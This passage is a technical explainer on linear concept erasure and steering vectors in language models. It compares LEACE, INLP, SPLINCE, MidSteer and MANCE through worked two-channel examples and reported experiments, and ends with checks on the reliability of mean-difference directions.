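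This is the decomposition in Haufe and colleagues' Theorem 1. LEACE deletes the score times its pattern and returns the remainder ε plus the mean. The length of w cancels in the formula, so the LDA filter Σ_W⁻¹Δ gives the same edit.

We have to subtract along Δ to make the means equal, because subtracting along any other direction leaves some of the mean difference. We can read with vectors other than the filter, though. For any vector v where v·Δ isn't zero, subtracting Δ · [v·(x − mean)]/(v·Δ) makes the means equal. The filter is the choice of v that changes the activations least. In practice Δ is an estimate, so the erasure is exact only for the examples used to fit it.

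Belrose and colleagues write the formula in a whitened form that also covers concepts with more than two classes. They whiten the activation, project it onto the directions that correlate with the label, convert the result back to the original coordinates and subtract it from the activation. A yes/no concept has one such direction, u = Σ^(−1/2)Δ. LEACE reads and moves along u in the whitened coordinates, which means reading with the filter and moving along Δ in the original ones.

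Because the derivation treats each channel separately, LEACE also gives the smallest change when some channels count more than others. Belrose and colleagues prove this for every measure of length defined by an inner product, including length in standard deviations.

### Three edits on two channels

In the two-channel Gaussian example, the groups have means (±1.5, 0) and the filter points along (1, 2). The table compares LEACE with two orthogonal projections, each of which reads and subtracts along a single vector.

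| Edit | Edited activation | Group means afterwards | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | (−2x₂, x₂) | (0, 0) for both | 2.67 |
| Project out Δ | (0, x₂) | (0, 0) for both | 3.27 |
| Project out the filter | (0.8x₁ − 0.4x₂, −0.4x₁ + 0.2x₂) | ±(1.2, −0.6) | 0.53 |

Projecting out Δ sets channel 1 to zero. This erases the concept, but it also removes −2x₂, the part of channel 1's noise that channel 2 predicts, which is unrelated to the label. LEACE keeps this part, so its mean squared change to the activations is smaller by 0.60, the variance of −2x₂.

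Projecting out the filter makes the smallest change but fails to erase the concept. The old probe now gives every activation a score of zero, but the group means are still far apart, and a new probe along (2, −1) reaches an AUROC of about 0.97. It misclassifies about 10% of the examples, compared with 1% for the original filter.

If we know the label of every example, we don't need the filter, which LEACE uses to estimate the label. A follow-up post on EleutherAI's blog shows that the best edit is then a plain shift along Δ. With equal groups, we subtract Δ/2 from examples with the concept and add Δ/2 to the others. In our example, the mean squared change is then 2.25. It is 0.42 larger with LEACE because the filter's score is noisy.

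The shift depends on the label, so it can add new information about the label to the activations. In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that networks trained from scratch on the shifted data often learned to detect the concept better than networks trained on the original data. LEACE can't add such information because its edit depends only on the activation.

### Why removing probe weights takes many rounds

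Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats the operation in the last row of the table. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train a linear classifier to predict the concept, project the activations onto the subspace orthogonal to its weights, and train a new classifier on the result. They continue until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

They explain the repetition by saying that several linear directions can each capture part of a concept. The equal-means theorem gives a more exact reason. After several rounds, the remaining mean difference is the part of Δ outside the span of the removed weight vectors, so INLP can stop only when that span contains Δ. One round would be enough if the weights pointed along Δ, so a heavily penalised classifier should need fewer rounds than a lightly penalised one. In the two-channel example, a second round removes the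 only direction left, which reduces every activation to zero and brings the total change to 3.42.

Ravfogel and colleagues justify each step by noting that an orthogonal projection moves every activation to the nearest point where the classifier can't detect the concept. This minimises the change to the activations for one classifier, but erasure has to stop every classifier from detecting the concept.

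One test of INLP used GloVe vectors for 7,500 words with a male association, 7,500 with a female association and 7,500 neutral ones. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male from female words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network was still 85.0% accurate.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compares these 35 rounds with a single projection along the mean difference. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and preserved more of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words. INLP did better on a standard test of biased word associations. Haghighatkhah and colleagues doubt that INLP removes subtler bias, partly because most of its effects appeared only after gender was already hidden from linear classifiers.

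### LEACE's first experiments

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE in 2023 on older models. In one test, they erased gender from the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, as it processed short biographies. A classifier's accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the erased activations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the difference grew to 0.158. Erasing gender over a whole dataset doesn't guarantee equal treatment within each profession. Ravfogel and colleagues note that a classifier may still be able to recover gender among nurses alone, for example.

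In another test, the concept to erase was part of speech, with 18 categories such as noun and verb. LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's activations. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, but a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than by guessing.

Belrose and colleagues then erased part of speech at every layer of several larger models. They fitted the edits from the first layer to the last, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. They measured the damage by how many bits each model needed to encode a byte of text, where fewer is better.

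| Edit to LLaMA 7B | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| Erase random directions | 0.69 |
| LEACE | 1.73 |
| Orthogonal projection | 3.24 |

A predictor that uses only token frequencies needs 2.90 bits, so the orthogonal projection left the model worse than one that ignores context. Both edits remove the directions along which the class means differ, but they keep different things, and this matters a great deal for a model that cannot adapt to the edit. The orthogonal projection also left out the constant vector that preserves the mean, so reading with the wrong vector may not explain the whole gap.

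### When is the mean difference the safest push?

Nora Belrose, the first author of the LEACE paper, also argued for steering along Δ in an EleutherAI blog post. Suppose the model has its own version of the concept, which may not quite match our labels, and computes it with a linear score β·x + α, where we don't know β. Belrose assumes only that this score predicts our labels better than a constant guess does.

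This implies that β·Δ > 0. If β·Δ were zero or negative, the model's average score would be no higher for examples with the concept than for those without it, and by Jensen's inequality the model couldn't beat a constant guess. Conversely, any β with β·Δ > 0 beats a constant guess when given a suitable offset and positive scale.

A small push along Δ therefore always raises the model's score. For any other direction, some permitted β makes the push lower the score, so Δ is the best direction in the worst case. In our example, a model with β = (1, −1) has a higher average score when the concept is present, since β·Δ = 3, but a push along the filter direction (1, 2) lowers its score.

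The guarantee covers only the sign of the change. The model's score may respond very weakly to Δ, and if we knew β, the most efficient push would be along β. The worst case may also be far from what happens in trained networks. The guarantee also depends heavily on its assumption, which excludes every linear readout for which a push along Δ would move the score the wrong way. In Galeone and colleagues' experiment with invented names, adding the mean difference made the model refuse less often, so whatever controlled refusals there probably didn't satisfy the assumption.

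The post's goal is to find one vector that, when added to every activation, moves an unknown readout in a chosen direction. LEACE is meant to prevent every linear readout from detecting the concept, so it must remove a different amount from each activation. Both tasks change the activation along Δ, but the filter is useful only for LEACE, where it estimates how much to remove.

### When does steering amount to LEACE?

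Some steering methods remove a concept by projecting out the steering vector. If s is the mean difference scaled to length 1, they replace x with

x − (s·x)s.

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *MidSteer* that this edit is identical to LEACE if the activations are whitened and have mean zero. This follows from the formula for LEACE, because whitening makes the filter and the mean difference the same vector.

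Ordinary hidden states aren't whitened. Projecting s out of centred activations still equalises the means, but this is the second edit in our table, and it changes the activations more than necessary. Without whitening, the two edits agree in one case, when Δ is an eigenvector of Σ, because the filter then points along Δ.

The same paper extends LEACE from erasing concepts to exchanging them. Subtracting twice the LEACE term swaps the two group means, so examples with the concept come to look like examples without it and vice versa. MidSteer itself turns concept 1 into concept 2 without the reverse change. If c₁ and c₂ are the covariances of the activation with the two labels, and w₁ = Σ⁻¹c₁, its formula reduces to

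x + (c₂ − c₁) · [w₁·(x − mean)]/(w₁·c₁).

MidSteer therefore reads concept 1 with its filter and writes the difference between the two patterns.

Gaintseva and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat write helpful text instead of toxic text. The table shows their results at the highest strength they report in detail. A classifier scored toxicity, and a language model rated from 0 to 10 how well the outputs still expressed four unrelated concepts, such as sarcasm and mathematics.

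| Method | Toxicity | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.371 | 8.46 |
| Read and write with the mean difference | 0.380 | 3.11 |
| LEACE swap | 0.346 | 8.47 |
| MidSteer | 0.281 | 8.48 |

The methods in the second and third rows write along the same direction and differ mainly in how they read. Reading with the filter avoided nearly all the damage to other concepts. But the plain method also doesn't subtract the mean activation, so it may push every input by the same large amount. We can't tell from the table how much of the damage comes from this and how much from the reading vector. The damage also grew sharply with strength, since the plain method still scored 8.45 on unrelated concepts at a lower setting.

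### Keeping a second concept

LEACE minimises the total change without regard to which other concepts it affects. If we erase concept A, the mean difference of another concept B changes from Δ_B to

Δ_B − Δ_A · (w_A·Δ_B)/(w_A·Δ_A).

Erasing A leaves B's mean difference unchanged only if A's filter doesn't respond to B's pattern. The two patterns must therefore be perpendicular after whitening, and being perpendicular in the original coordinates isn't enough.

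Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add the requirement that Δ_B must stay exactly the same. Their method, SPLINCE, makes the smallest change that satisfies both conditions. For two yes/no concepts, it still subtracts along Δ_A, but it reads with

v = w_A − w_B · (w_A·Δ_B)/(w_B·Δ_B),

a version of A's filter corrected so that v·Δ_B = 0.

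Suppose a second concept in our two-channel example raises both channels by 0.3. LEACE changes its mean difference from (0.3, 0.3) to (−0.6, 0.3), which reverses the sign in channel 1. SPLINCE maps every activation to (x₂, x₂), which preserves the mean difference. But the mean squared change is 4.02, more than the 3.42 from setting all activations to zero. This is an extreme case, because with only two channels the erased activations have a single direction left. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, SPLINCE puts preserving the second concept ahead of keeping the change small, and that it sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

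They also prove that the choice between these edits doesn't matter if we then train a new linear classifier without regularization. LEACE, projecting out Δ and SPLINCE turn our activations into (−2x₂, x₂), (0, x₂) and (x₂, x₂). All three contain only x₂, so the new classifier makes the same predictions from each. After any of these edits, a least-squares decoder explains about a third less of the variance in B's label than it did before. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) uses the share of explained variance lost after LEACE to measure how much two concepts interfere.

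The choice does matter when the rest of the model is frozen. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models prompts about people in various professions and measured the odds of "he" over "she" as the next word. They wanted to erase stereotypes, such as the association of plumbers with men, but keep facts, such as that a waitress is a woman. All three edits removed the influence of stereotypes almost completely. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" rose for each unit of factual maleness.

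| Model | No edit | Orthogonal projection | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLINCE left the most factual influence in every model. In the two Llama 2 models, it raised that influence well above its original level, so preserving a covariance does not always preserve the model's behaviour. In Llama 2 7B, LEACE came closest to the unedited value.

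### What a nonlinear probe can still find

A probe can still distinguish two groups with equal means if their covariances differ. If one group is more spread out than the other along some direction, the probe can use the distance from the mean. In our Gaussian example the covariances are equal, so LEACE removes all information about the label, but real activations are rarely Gaussian with equal covariances.

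Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, measured how much of a concept remains after erasure. They erased sycophancy, gender or safety from the middle layer of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. For each of the 39 combinations of model and concept, they trained a small neural network to predict the concept label from the edited activations. After LEACE, the network was still about 18 to 19 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common label.

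They also removed the two directions in which the groups' covariances differ most, after which the remaining advantage was about 9 points. Much of what LEACE leaves behind therefore seems to be in the covariances. The rest must come from smaller covariance differences or from differences in the shape of the distributions.

Their full method, MANCE++, begins with these two steps and then edits the activations repeatedly. It trains a nonlinear probe and computes the probe's gradient at each activation. It keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the directions in which similar natural activations vary, and removes a limited amount of the activation along that part. The table shows the nonlinear probe's average advantage when the edit was allowed to lower accuracy on a related control concept by at most 1 or 3 points. The number in brackets is how many combinations stayed within the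 limit.

| Method | Limit of 1 point | Limit of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38 of 39) | 18.6 (39 of 39) |
| LEACE and covariance step | 9.6 (30 of 39) | 8.9 (38 of 39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33 of 39) | 0.0 (37 of 39) |

A version that followed the full gradient, without the restriction to natural directions, left an advantage of 6 to 10 points and exceeded the limits more often. Pushing in an unusual direction apparently damages other concepts here, as the case for steering along the pattern assumed. But the averages for MANCE++ are somewhat too favorable, because Avitan and colleagues chose its best step using the same test examples on which they report the result. LEACE has only one step, so its averages don't benefit from such a choice.

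A concept hidden from one kind of probe may still be detectable by another. LEACE guarantees erasure against all linear decoders and takes a few seconds to fit. The evidence for MANCE++, which takes about eight minutes, is that newly trained networks of one size failed to recover the concept.

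## When does the mean difference give the wrong direction?

The mean difference Δ can mislead when the examples with the concept also differ from the rest in some other respect, when the model doesn't use what Δ describes, when the concept changes activations differently in different examples, or when the estimate is poor. Each problem has a partial remedy, but none replaces steering the model and checking the effect on individual examples.

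### Concepts that occur together

Suppose we want the direction of a concept c, but a second concept b also changes the activations. Let y_c and y_b be their labels (1 or 0) and v_c and v_b their patterns:

x = v_c y_c + v_b y_b + noise.

Half of the examples contain c. Concept b is present in 80% of these and in 20% of the others. Apart from the average noise, the mean activation is v_c + 0.8v_b with c and 0.2v_b without it, so

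Δ_c = v_c + 0.6v_b.

If c is truthfulness and b is a formal style, steering along Δ_c pushes the text toward formality as well as truthfulness. Collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't help, because the 0.6 comes from how often the two concepts occur together.

If we also have labels for b, we can regress the activations on both labels at once. This estimates how the activation changes with one label while the other stays the same. The formula of Haufe and colleagues for several scores, A = ΣWΣ_ŝ⁻¹, does this once we replace the scores with the labels:

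A = Cov(x, y)Cov(y)⁻¹,

where y contains both labels. If the noise is unrelated to the labels, the columns of A are v_c and v_b. In this dataset, the formula for c reduces to

v_c = (Δ_c − 0.6Δ_b)/0.64,

where Δ_b = v_b + 0.6v_c is the mean difference for b.

How a filter for c handles b depends on the noise. Suppose c raises channel 1 by one and b raises both channels by one, so v_c = (1, 0), v_b = (1, 1) and Δ_c = (1.6, 0.6). The table shows the least-squares filter when both channels have independent noise of equal variance.

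| Noise variance per channel | Filter for c | Effect of b on the score, relative to c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | 0 |
| 0.01 | (1, −0.88) | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | (1, −0.31) | 0.69 |
| 1 | (1, 0.25) | 1.25 |

With little noise, the filter cancels b as it cancelled the heartbeat. With a lot of noise, it uses b as extra evidence for c, because the two tend to occur together. Converting any of these filters to a pattern, by multiplying it by the total covariance, gives a vector along (1.6, 0.6), which includes b. Pushing along the filter (1, −1) doesn't solve this either, because that vector equals 2v_c − v_b and would lower b while raising c.

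The regression has to use the labels, not the scores of two probes. At a noise variance of 0.1, applying the original formula to the scores of two least-squares filters gives a pattern along (1, −0.62) for c, whereas using the labels gives the correct (1, 0).

The main limit of this remedy is that someone has to think of b and label it. Any concept without labels stays in the estimate. Correlation between the labels also makes the estimate less precise, multiplying its variance by 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. This factor is 1.6 in our example, but 5.3 if b is present in 95% of examples with c and 5% of those without it. If the two concepts always occur together, no regression can separate them. Researchers can instead break the correlation when they build the dataset, as Fel and colleagues did by showing every bird on both backgrounds. But this also works only for properties they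 know they need to hold constant.

Haufe and colleagues discuss the same problem for brain processes. Most of the methods they cover can't separate processes that are active together, so a map of one process also highlights the channels of the other. They still consider such a map interpretable, because those channels do vary with the process under study. The correlation between the processes may come from how the brain works or from a poorly designed experiment in which the stimuli occur together, and they say data analysis can't determine which. Accepting this overlap makes sense for a map, but a steering vector that contains v_b also changes the second concept.

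### Association and cause

Even without a second concept, the mean difference only describes an association in a dataset. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) worked out which causal conclusions such associations support in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*. They distinguish between experiments where the researcher sets a stimulus and then records the brain, and experiments where the researcher records the brain and then a response, such as a hand movement.

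They also distinguish two ways a channel can be relevant. It is relevant to an encoding model if it varies with the stimulus or response when we look at that channel alone. It is relevant to a decoding model if it improves the prediction when all the other channels are available.

| Relevant to encoding | Relevant to decoding | Researcher sets a stimulus | Researcher records a response |
|---|---|---|---|
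| Yes | Not tested | Effect of the stimulus | Possibly a cause |
| No | Not tested | Not an effect | Not a cause |
| Not tested | Yes or no | No conclusion | No conclusion |
| Yes | Yes | Effect, direct or indirect | Possibly a cause |
| Yes | No | Indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
| No | No | Neither an effect nor context | Neither a cause nor context |

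The second channel in the heartbeat example "provides context", since it only helps the decoder cancel noise. Conversely, a decoder can give no weight to a channel that the stimulus affects. If the stimulus changes channel 1 and channel 1 changes channel 2, then channel 2 adds no information about the stimulus once we know channel 1.

When an experiment records a response, a channel can be relevant to encoding without causing the response, because a hidden process may drive both. Researchers can't rule this out by assigning responses at random, as they can with stimuli, so only the encoding model in a stimulus experiment supports a clear causal conclusion by itself.

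Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to EEG recordings of 18 men who saw on-screen instructions either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. The encoding model alone could identify effects of the instruction but couldn't tell which were direct. Comparing it with a decoding model suggested that the instruction directly affected rhythms in sensorimotor or visual areas, but affected those in higher areas, such as the anterior cingulate cortex, only through other brain processes. These effects are direct only relative to the recorded channels, since an unrecorded process could always lie between the instruction and the rhythm.

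Labelled text mostly resembles the stimulus case, because the text comes first and the activation can't change it. But the conclusion for that case depends on randomisation, and nobody assigns the concept at random in existing texts such as reviews. Prompts that differ only in a randomly chosen instruction are much closer to a proper stimulus experiment, though they show the effect of the whole instruction, not just the intended concept.

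A label that comes from the model's own output falls under the response case. Sadeghi and Becker's direction for questions that a model couldn't answer is an example, because they sorted the questions by whether the model answered correctly. Under the rules, such a mean difference shows only a possible cause of the behaviour.

Even a perfect stimulus experiment doesn't justify steering, because it shows only that the concept changes the activation, not that changing the activation changes the behaviour.

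The rule that excludes causes in the response case may also fail in neural networks. It assumes faithfulness, meaning that influences don't cancel so exactly that they leave no statistical dependence. But a network that reads a concept with a good filter produces such cancellations. In the two-channel Gaussian example, suppose the behaviour is x₁ + 2x₂. Channel 2 then strongly influences the behaviour, but its covariance with the behaviour is −0.30 + 2 × 0.15 = 0, so the rule would wrongly exclude it as a cause.

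We can fix this by intervening. Haufe and colleagues mention optogenetics, in which researchers control neurons with light and measure the effect on behaviour. This reverses the roles of the variables, so an interpretable forward model has to describe how behaviour depends on brain activity. The equivalent for a language model is to make many small random changes to the activations and regress the behaviour on those changes, which estimates the gradient g. The estimate is only valid near the original activations, and g may differ between prompts.

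### Concepts without a single direction

Adding one vector to every activation makes sense only if the concept changes activations roughly the same way each time. Suppose two thirds of the examples change by v and the other third by −v. The mean difference is v/3, and adding it moves a third of the examples in the wrong direction.

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found failures on this scale. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat with mean differences for 36 behaviours and tested each vector on 500 new multiple-choice questions. For every question, they measured how much steering changed the log-odds of the answer that showed the behaviour over the answer that didn't.

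Steering had a positive effect on average, but it made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also compares the six behaviours that were easiest to steer with the six hardest. For the easiest six, the log-odds rose by 2.1 to 3.2 on average, depending on the prompt format, and 9.5% to 22.5% of questions moved the wrong way. For the hardest six, about half of the questions moved the wrong way, and the average effect was negative with some formats.

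Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours could be steered well. One was agreement, the average cosine between the mean difference and the difference within each pair. When the pairs' differences point in different directions, they partly cancel and the mean difference is short. The thesis shows this with the ratio of the typical length of a pair's difference to the length of the mean difference, which was around 2 for the behaviours that were easiest to steer and above 4 for the hardest. If all the pairs' differences were equally long, these ratios would correspond to average cosines of about 0.5 and below 0.25.

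The other predictor was how well the examples with and without the behaviour separated along Δ. Braun and colleagues measured this as the gap between the two groups' mean scores divided by their typical standard deviation. The two groups formed clearly separate clusters for the easiest behaviours and overlapping ones for the hardest.

The thesis also projected the activations onto the directions of an LDA filter and a logistic probe. Even the hard behaviours showed little or no overlap along these directions. This doesn't show that the model represents those behaviours clearly, because the thesis fitted and tested each direction on the same 1,000 activations, far fewer than the 4,096 dimensions.

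Neither separation along Δ nor agreement among the individual differences always predicts whether steering will work. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, Gemma's two groups overlapped heavily along Δ, yet pushing along Δ still changed the model's behaviour on average. Agreement can also mislead when all the pairs share something other than the concept. Braun and colleagues tried seven prompt formats, some of which put an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour before every question. In the thesis, the individual differences agreed much more closely when the prompts included instructions or worked examples, but these formats didn't steer more reliably. The agreement probably increased because every pair contained the same two contrasting instructions, whose wording added a consistent difference.

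Vectors for the same behaviour from different formats had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86, but they steered about equally well on average. This suggests that much of a mean difference can be specific to the format and have little effect on the answer.

A more flexible edit might help, such as adding a different vector to each group of examples. But the method then has fewer examples for estimating each vector, and it has to recognise at run time which group an activation belongs to. According to the thesis, a complicated edit can fit the training examples well but generalise poorly. Subdividing the data may also fail to produce a useful direction if the concept changes only the spread of the activations and not their mean, as is the case for some of the information LEACE leaves behind.

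These results come from one model tested on multiple-choice questions. Braun and colleagues expect them to hold for other methods that add a constant vector, but aren't sure about methods that also multiply the activation by a matrix.

### Errors in the estimate

Braun and colleagues found that vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples varied too much within a prompt format to allow comparison between formats. With 200 to 500 examples, the cosines between repeated estimates exceeded 0.99, again partly because large samples overlap. More data removes only random error. The instruction formats gave stable vectors after just ten pairs, but those vectors didn't steer any better.

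A few extreme coordinates can make the random error much worse. Haufe and colleagues describe EEG recordings in which a weak brain signal follows the label closely, while an artefact with a much larger amplitude correlates only slightly with the label. The artefact may still dominate the covariance pattern. Suppose the concept raises one coordinate by 1, and another coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and a correlation of 0.02 with the label. With equal groups, the second coordinate's entry in Δ is 2 × 0.02 × 100 = 4. With 500 examples, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.045, which gives an entry of about 9.

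For a map, Haufe and colleagues suggest using each channel's correlation with the label in such cases, although this did worse than the covariance in their simulation. For a steering vector, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation doesn't help, because converting the mean difference back to the original coordinates restores Δ. Limiting extreme values before averaging does change the direction. So does moving part of the way from Δ toward the filter, which shrinks components with high variance. Either method may also remove a coordinate that the model uses.

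The mean difference also depends on where we measure it. Part of the low agreement between Braun and colleagues' prompt formats probably arises because they recorded activations just before the model answered in some formats and at the answer itself in others. They point out that these positions require different computations. We can avoid this mismatch by computing Δ from the same kind of text and at the same token position as the steering, as in Sadeghi and Becker's control with matched texts. In open-ended writing, however, the vector acts at many tokens, and no single position matches them all.

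### Checks on a mean difference

The easiest check is to test whether the label correlates with other properties of the texts, such as length, topic, source or, in multiple-choice data, the letter of the answer. For each property that correlates with the label, the regression on both labels shows how much the direction changes when we account for that property. If the change is large, steering with the original Δ would also have changed that property.

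A researcher can check for random error by splitting the examples into two random halves, keeping pairs together, and computing Δ from each. If the errors are spread over many dimensions, a cosine of 0.8 between the two estimates implies a cosine of about 0.94 between the Δ computed from all the examples and the mean difference that unlimited data would give. The researcher should then compare Δ between different prompt formats, since random halves of one dataset share its biases.

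For paired data, the ratio of the typical individual difference's length to the mean difference's length shows whether the pairs agree on a direction. If n pairs had no direction in common, this ratio would be about √n, or 22 for 500 pairs. Two other useful checks are how much of the squared length of the mean difference Δ comes from its few largest coordinates, and whether steering still works without them.

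The most informative check is a small steering experiment on new prompts, in the format where the vector will be used. It should compare Δ with random directions and a regularised probe, at steering strengths that cause equal side effects, and report both the average effect and the share of prompts that move the wrong way. It should also measure the behaviours most likely to be confounded with the concept, because a truthfulness vector may also make answers more formal or evasive, which the average gain in truthfulness won't show.
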